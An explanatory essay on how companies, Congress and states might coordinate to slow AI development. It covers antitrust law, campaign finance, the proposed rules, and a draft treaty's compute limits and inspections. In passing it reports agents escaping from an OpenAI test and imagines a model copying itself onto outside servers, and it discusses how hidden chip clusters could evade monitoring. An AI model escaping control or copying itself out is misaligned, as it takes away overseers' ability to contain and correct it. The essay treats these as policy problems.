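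But that statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. As Mondaq points out, it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop models, how capable to make them or when to release them. The law is therefore clearer about how companies can help each other without slowing down than about whether they can agree to slow down. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

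Legal experts disagree about how an agreement between AI companies to slow down would fare in court. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have hurt their legal position by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks they should have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, replies that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that existing legal doctrine protects it.

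A court may soon consider whether AI companies can legally agree to slow development. Four subscribers to AI products have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made such an agreement illegally and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination to the July statement. The plaintiffs want AI to slow down for safety, but they object to private companies deciding how. A lawsuit like this can be expensive even if it fails, and it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joint statements.

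The law is a much weaker excuse for not slowing down individually. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires no agreement, only that each company watches the other and responds. American law generally doesn't punish companies merely for behaving alike, though plaintiffs may cite public signals between them as evidence of a secret deal. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting to show the public that AI is in safe hands. He said OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs it expects to make its models much more capable. Competition law is therefore a partial answer to Grace, because it helps explain why the four men haven't signed a joint promise about speed, but each could still slow his own company and say publicly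 what he would need to see from the others to continue.

### Do these calls protect the companies that make them?

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow their competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal competition law, said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He thinks they are asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that a few companies with the same commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver. According to Clubic, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared the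 plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Inc. Russia reports that after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, an OpenAI executive said such releases could undermine the leading laboratories' business model. Those laboratories would therefore gain commercially from rules against such models, whether or not the rules improved safety. Altman has acknowledged that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, as an argument for concentrating control of AI in a few companies. He also said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that didn't let the largest developers close the market or look like collusion.

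A company can profit from a true warning, so a profit motive doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. It is a good reason to look at whom a given rule would burden. A limit on the speed of AI development that applies only to the most capable models mainly restrains the companies that have them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down while the follower races to catch up, which erodes the leader's advantage. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unwise to ask for such a rule.

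Other rules could have the effect the critics fear. Audits and safety reports have fixed costs that a trillion-dollar company can easily afford but that might put a newcomer out of business. If all the leading companies slowed down at once, they would also keep their relative positions while spending less on the race. If they chose the capability threshold themselves, they could set it just above their own models, so that it would first restrict whoever tried to overtake them.

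Gomez's objection is mostly about who makes the rules, and advocates of pacing can accept it without giving up on pacing. The plaintiffs in the class action and the company chiefs they are suing both say that AI should develop more slowly. They disagree about whether the companies should arrange this among themselves.

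## How public demand becomes law

If Congress set the pace of AI development by law, AI companies would not have to agree on a slowdown among themselves or trust one another to keep to it.

In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, the philosopher Juvshik compares restraint to a city's subway. Every resident benefits from having one, but each would rather ride without paying for it. Likewise, a company that keeps training while its rivals pause gets ahead of them and still benefits from the safety their caution brings. Juvshik argues that where trust and goodwill don't stop free riders, regulation is often the only alternative, and that it has to be enforceable. For AI, he has in mind a federal authority that can impose heavy fines or shut down experiments. In the lower-danger game above, a large enough penalty for rushing solved the problem.

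But people who want such a law must first get it passed, and that is a collective action problem too.

### Why a majority can lose

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A law benefits the same people whether or not they helped campaign for it. In a large group, one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others.

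Suppose a safety law would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people and would cost one company $2 billion. The public would gain $10 billion, five times what the company would lose. Suppose also that either side can shift the law's chance of passing by one percentage point with a $10 million campaign. The company expects a campaign to save it $20 million, so it pays for one. The public could expect to gain $100 million from its own campaign, but each person would gain only $1. They could fund it by contributing ten cents each, but anyone who didn't contribute would still benefit from the campaign.

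Olson argued that a large group can still organise if it can force its members to pay, as a state does with taxes, or if it offers contributors something that others don't get, as a trade union might offer insurance. It can also succeed if one member would come out ahead even after paying for the whole campaign alone.

The people who gain most directly from fast AI development are the developers' investors, chip suppliers and stock-owning employees. They are few and already organised, while the risk of losing control of AI falls on everybody, including children and foreigners who cannot vote in American elections. Olson's theory therefore predicts that the law will favour speed more than the public does.

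The fit isn't perfect. Fast development also has unorganised beneficiaries, such as patients who don't yet know they will need a drug AI could help find. And since extinction would kill shareholders too, the industry has an interest in speed only if it thinks the risk is fairly low. Some of its employees disagree. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who both support a ban.

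The federal lawmaking process is a further obstacle. A bill must get through committee, pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a presidential veto. If it had an independent 70% chance at each of these four stages, it would have only a 24% chance of becoming law. As NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out, a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than its advocates can pass it.

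Opponents of regulation face the same obstacle when they need a new law. In 2025, Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax bill. States have therefore remained free to act while Congress has done little.

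### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and Public First wanted stricter oversight. NDTV Profit and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) give these figures:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
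| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The two networks' biggest direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million to defeat him. But NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after this race that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million.

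Both networks then largely withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Candidates they backed didn't always agree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

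The side asking for regulation spent more, which is surprising under Olson's theory. His last exception probably explains it, since a few rich donors cared enough to pay for a campaign that would benefit everyone. But this makes the campaign dependent on a company that would itself be regulated.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes. According to Common Dreams (2026), Bullock says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since said he will make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts this, but he suggests a good way to test it, which is for someone to write the bill Amodei's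 essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

### What voters voted on

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and many of them had campaigned against the AI industry. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the 56% total as covering both AI and data centres. Ballots in ten states also included 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and by one count voters approved all but one.

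AI is now an issue people vote on, but mostly because of data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports on an August poll of 1,000 adults in which people explained their views on data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, noise and other effects on the quality of life in 15%, and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

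Olson's theory also helps explain this. The burdens of a data centre fall mainly on one town, whose residents can meet, see what is being built and vote on it. Each resident has much more influence over that building than over the future of superintelligence.

The result had other causes too. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The survey researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after accounting for partisanship and ideology, but this doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote. Legislators can become cautious without proof, though, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects them to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

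Restrictions on data centres could also slow AI without any law about AI. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, has promised a moratorium on building them, and the state accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. But developers may build elsewhere, and a construction ban doesn't distinguish computers that would train a superintelligence from those that would store hospital records. Nor does it require anyone to test a model.

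### What each rule could stop

AI rules can make developers disclose what they are doing, make them test their models, or let officials stop them. Disclosure and testing can reveal a danger, but someone must then be able and willing to act on it. The main measures that governments have adopted, or politicians and companies have proposed, differ most in whether anyone could halt a training run.

| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Disclosure or testing | Power to block a release | Power to halt training |
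|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Audits by an outside evaluator | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Official evaluations, demands for documents | Yes, in the EU | No direct power |
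| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Mandatory tests, audits, embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, case by case |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | In committee | Reviews by a new department | Yes | Yes, for all advanced AI at first |

Trump, the heads or founders of five companies, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under this voluntary agreement, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and give the results to a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no prescribed way of testing. Ignoring an auditor's warning would break a company's promise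 but would not be illegal. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", though the accord allows that its promises might later become legal duties, according to the long excerpts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

California's law is binding on companies, but it mostly requires disclosure. The largest frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. New York's legislature first passed a bill that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law.

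The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model itself, demand that the developer reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. American developers are subject to these rules because they want European customers. But the rules give the Commission little power over a model that a company in California trains and uses only internally, and most of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July were running on such a model.

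By contrast, the Sanders and Casar bill would stop development until officials allow it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the bill generally covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, about what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. This helps the bill's supporters, because a president who disliked the department could not end the pause by refusing to staff it. But it could also make a temporary pause indefinite without Congress choosing that.

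After the pause, developers would need the department's authorization. The department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the bill would also restrict systems that could help create it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

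A ban must define what it prohibits, and the definition in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has already changed. An early summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have included models already on sale. The bill they introduced covers AI that surpasses people across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is narrower, but a developer may not know whether a model meets it until after training. The computing threshold avoids that problem because a developer can calculate beforehand how many operations a training run will use, but it also covers models that turn out to be harmless.

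The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants it at the top of the Democrats' agenda from the first day. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would probably need Republican votes in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

Amodei's five principles would apply to developers at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets them out in detail:

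1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as before they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or auditors it approves, tests the models. Officials can block release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Each company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and officials can extend the wait.
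5. Models above set levels of capability have to meet matching safety and security standards, or officials can stop their training or deployment.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he is asking for powers to halt training that no American government now has under the measures above. The fourth principle differs from the others because the basic wait would apply without anyone first showing that a model is dangerous.

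Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks a wait of this length would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

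People who want a regulator with the power to halt training and people who want a ban disagree mainly about whether tests can identify a dangerous model early enough. If they can, a ban gives up the benefits of all the safe models. Otherwise, the regulator will sometimes approve a model it should have stopped, and one such mistake could be enough for humanity to lose control of AI. Officials could reduce this risk by requiring developers to prove that a model is safe, instead of requiring the regulator to prove that it is dangerous. But if tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield think, an honest regulator would then approve almost nothing, which would be close to a ban.

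Nearly all these measures focus on prevention, through tests before release, limits on use and checks on training. They do less to prepare companies and governments to act together if prevention fails. One reason is that companies tend to spend too little on emergency planning, because each bears the whole cost of its own planning while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

Nuclear plant operators and public health agencies prepare for similar problems by agreeing on procedures in advance and keeping permanent channels for using them. AI companies could tell each other and the government what they would do if, for example, a model copied itself onto outside servers, including what evidence would make them act, who would decide, and which systems they would shut down. Each company could then spot gaps between its plans and the others' before an emergency. The disconnection power in the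 Sanders and Casar bill would help in an emergency, but officials would still need to know whom to call and what else might fail when they used it.

### How far one country's law can reach

Trump's administration opposes mandatory restraint at home mainly because it wants the United States to stay ahead. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Trump as calling unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative". In September 2026, he told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. His Executive Order 14409 includes measures against security risks but rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. The government instead relies on voluntary steps, such as a process for developers to share models with it before release.

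In its strongest form, the argument against an American law is that it would slow only the developers America can regulate. China's developers could keep going, and if they took the lead, a government that American voters cannot influence would decide how safe the most powerful AI should be. A licensing office might also be slow to approve useful systems, and established companies might learn to use it against newcomers.

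The reply is that much of the pressure on American developers comes from each other, and a domestic law can bind all of them at once. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. Suppose these two American companies are two months apart and the best Chinese developer is eight months behind the leader. Without a law, the leader could spend two months on safety before its American rival caught up. Under a law that slowed both companies equally, it could spend eight months before the Chinese developer caught up.

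The administration's argument is therefore much stronger against a long or permanent ban than against a slowdown of a few months. Its strength also depends on the size of the lead and on whether China would use an American slowdown to catch up. A country that used up its whole lead would be level with its rival, the position in which Roussel and colleagues found racing most tempting. Congress would do better to keep part of the lead unless China agreed to slow down too.

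## What an agreement between states would need

Congress can punish a developer that breaks its laws, but no higher authority can punish the United States or China for breaking a treaty. A treaty between them would last only as long as each preferred staying in to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett called such treaties self-enforcing in his 1994 work on environmental agreements. In his model, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, taking into account how the others would respond.

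Barrett found that such treaties often achieve little. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 2.5 to themselves, and each cut is worth 1 to every one of the ten. If all ten cut, each gains 7.5. If only three sign and cut, they gain 0.5 each, while the other seven gain 3 each without cutting. A fourth country would gain only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. None of the three leaves, because the remaining two would then lose by continuing and would stop, and the country that left would lose its 0.5. The treaty stays at three members, although all ten countries would be better off if they all joined.

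A ban on superintelligence might keep more members, because a country that left to build one would lose the safety of a world without it. If its system escaped control, the country would suffer with everyone else. A country therefore has its own reason to stay if it thinks the danger is high, as in a stag hunt. If it thinks the danger is lower, it may still want everyone to hold back, but it would do best by cheating.

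### What would keep the members in

In the lower-danger game above, mutual restraint is worth 0.7125 to each country, a mutual rush 0.65, and rushing alone 0.9. Suppose a country that has signed an agreement thinks about rushing in secret. With probability *d*, its rival finds out early enough to rush too, and the cheat gets 0.65. Otherwise it gets 0.9. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

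0.7125 ≥ 0.65*d* + 0.9(1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be at least 75%. If discovery also brings sanctions that cost the cheat 0.125, a 50% chance of discovery is enough. Heavier penalties can make up for weaker inspections, but no penalty deters a country that is sure nobody will notice.

A limit is useful only if it applies to something other countries can observe, and if they can detect a breach early enough to act before the violator has a dangerous system.

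The number of countries that must join depends on how long the agreement has to last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Two members might be enough for a short slowdown, but a halt lasting decades would need nearly every country that could buy or make AI chips.

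The agreement also needs a way to end. If it expired on a known date, members would stockpile chips and ideas for the race that would follow, and cheating in the last months would put little future cooperation at risk. An agreement that ends when AI is safe enough avoids this, but somebody has to decide when that is, and a member that disliked the decision could still withdraw.

### A draft treaty

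Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, have drafted an agreement intended to meet these requirements. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries that joined would receive security and access to AI infrastructure, and the coalition could impose sanctions on those that refused.

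The draft limits training by the total number of computing operations. A training run below 10²² operations would need no approval. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and it would forbid larger ones. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and some models that are already public took more operations than that to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

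These thresholds can be expressed as a number of chips running for a certain time. The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of this speed. Then 1,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations.

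| H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 days | 79 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The draft would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is so low because, as the table shows, a group with 16 chips would need five years to cross the upper threshold, while one with 1,000 could do it in a month.

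As the last row shows, a government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations the same day. That wouldn't in itself be a catastrophe. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷ operations, the same data centre would need 289 days to train it, which might give other countries time to intervene. But nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI.

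### What inspectors could see, and what they could miss

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because nobody has yet built devices that can reliably monitor chips remotely and resist tampering by a government.

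Small clusters are much harder to find, since 16 chips draw only about 22 kilowatts. Someone who connected 63 such clusters over the internet would have 1,008 chips for about $31 million. If the chips worked together as efficiently as in a single building, they could cross the upper threshold in 29 days. Sending data between distant clusters slows training, but researchers keep finding ways to reduce the slowdown.

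Algorithmic research is even harder to observe, because it consists largely of ideas and small experiments. It also steadily reduces the computing needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. After five years at this rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations now. Models trained within the treaty's unchanged limit might by then be dangerous.

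The draft therefore restricts research that makes general AI more capable or verification harder. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Members would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. But a researcher with a good idea can keep it secret, and a government can employ researchers in a classified programme closed to foreign inspectors. The chip limits would catch such a programme only once it needed many chips.

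For open breaches, the draft provides for diplomacy and sanctions first, then other ways of disrupting the project in breach. The halt would end once certain conditions were met, such as years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build one. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

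Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they write that the political will for it "does not exist today". They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. They admit that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose secrets. They also admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk of someone else's secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build a superintelligence themselves. A leader who suspected a secret project could make that choice even if no such project existed.

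### How governments could lose the option

Waiting for political will is risky if restraint becomes harder in the meantime. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous. Barnett also worked on the MIRI draft, and he assumes a similar regime of training limits, monitored data centres and restrictions on research. He describes three main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

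One obstacle to an agreement is the spread of hardware. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but smugglers and lawful sellers are spreading chips to more places. Even if inspectors found 99% of the world's chips, the other 1% could be enough for a dangerous training run. Governments might also hoard chips before a ban or refuse to let rivals count those in military data centres.

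Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train now, and a hidden cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ in a year, the cluster would need about 500 years to train it without further improvements in algorithms.

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Dangerous model possible with 10²⁴ operations | Dangerous model possible with 16 chips running for a year |
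|---|---|---|
| 3 times | In about 4 years | In about 6 years |
| 60 times | In about 1 year | In about 18 months |

These dates depend on the assumed 10²⁶, but they show how much the time available depends on the pace of research. They also suggest that AI systems could shorten that time by speeding up AI research, as Anthropic's appear to be doing already. If AI systems could do this research by themselves, inspectors would learn much less from interviewing human researchers.

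An agreement could fail if somebody built or released a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a company published a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does), governments would have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere. If the company deleted the model without releasing it, the company still couldn't prove to other countries that no copy was left. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

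Some of these losses are easier to undo than others. Barnett thinks governments could reverse the industry's political influence or their own refusal to accept inspections. Recovering scattered chips would be difficult. Making people forget a better algorithm, or recalling a published model, would be almost impossible.

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, this argument is too strong, because someone could use it to demand drastic measures in any year. It better supports the measures he recommends: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China. These are much less burdensome than a halt, and they would make a later halt possible. One of them could still prove burdensome,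 because he would discourage chip sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from a few large cloud companies.

Barnett also sets a demanding standard, saying that a regime may fail altogether if it lets any catastrophically dangerous system through. That is reasonable if a single such system could kill everyone. But a regime that misses some dangerous systems could still be valuable to someone who wants two more years for alignment research, and it may remain feasible for longer. A hidden group with 16 chips can build only what the algorithms of its time allow, while large data centres could go much further if they were not monitored.

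### Restraining a rival without its agreement

If states cannot agree on a treaty, they might restrain each other by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat would deter each side from seeking dominance.

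The threat is believable only if a government would prefer carrying it out to joining the race. Suppose an attack always stops the rival's project and restores mutual restraint, but may start a war as bad as extinction. In the high-danger game, mutual restraint is worth 0.675 and a mutual rush 0.35, so attacking is better than rushing if the chance of such a war is below about 48%. In the lower-danger game, the values are 0.7125 and 0.65, so the chance must be below about 9%. Like the stag hunt, deterrence works best between governments already very afraid of superintelligence.

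Deterrence also requires states to know when to attack. A treaty can define a breach in advance, but a government watching a foreign data centre has to guess whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or serving customers. If it guesses wrong, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial service. Better algorithms make sabotage harder, because they let a state divide its project among smaller, hidden sites. But deterrence doesn't require an agreement, which makes it more relevant than a treaty while trust is low, and the fear of sabotage might persuade both sides to negotiate.

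A coalition of democracies would rely on its control of the chip supply. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that democracies secure a lead in AI by protecting the chip supply chain, developing AI quickly, and denying adversaries chips and the machines that make them. They would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined them. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make most of what an advanced chip requires, so such a coalition could act without China's consent. In his 2026 plan, democracies would use their lead to slow AI development and would govern its pace together.

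How long they could slow down depends on the size of the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate it at about six months, while Trump claims at least a year and perhaps two. Either might be enough for pacing, but both are far shorter than the decades the draft treaty allows for. Denying China chips could lengthen the lead, but it would also give China more reason to make its own, which would spread the production that Barnett wants to keep concentrated. China might also try to stop its rivals while they prepared to dominate it.

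Patell and Guest (2026) address that last danger in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. "Reassurance" is a less confusing word for this than "restraint", which could suggest slowing AI down. They don't claim that AI would make such domination possible, only that a rival who feared it might start a preventive war.

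It is difficult for the United States to reassure other countries, for two reasons. First, a promise it has strong reasons to keep today may be easy to break once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful, because few countries could then punish it. Second, even if the current president is sincere, a later one may not be, or power may change what the same president wants. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems. They doubt that public promises would be enough, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it.

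Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible to attack a rival's sovereignty. Simpler measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models' behavior, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems. They conclude that reassuring rivals would be very hard if those rivals were certain that the United States would gain such power, but more feasible if they were unsure.

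Suppose China's leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can give a country this kind of dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined chance that China loses its independence is 10%. If reassurance cut the 40% to 20%, the combined chance would fall to 5%. If China would risk war to avoid an 8% chance but not a 5% chance, this partial reassurance would be enough to keep the peace.

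Reassurance could also help a treaty, because a mutual pause is easier to sustain when losing the race would do a state less harm, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But unless it is part of an agreement to slow down, reassurance does nothing to prevent loss of control, and a government that felt safe from a rival's AI might see less reason to stop that rival from building it.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

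American and Chinese officials have discussed AI for some time, with modest results. Brookings, an American think tank, calls their May 2024 meeting in Geneva a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI".

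Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made a more specific proposal on 20 September. The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* reports that he wanted the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out export controls on chips. A treaty like MIRI's could hardly leave them out, since it would depend on knowing who has which chips.

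Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington a few days later. The official American account, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and said it respected the American choice of words without adopting it. So the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the sense of AI far beyond human ability.

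Trump ruled out more than a safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead shouldn't open its AI to a rival. Inspections would require the leading country to open its AI.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

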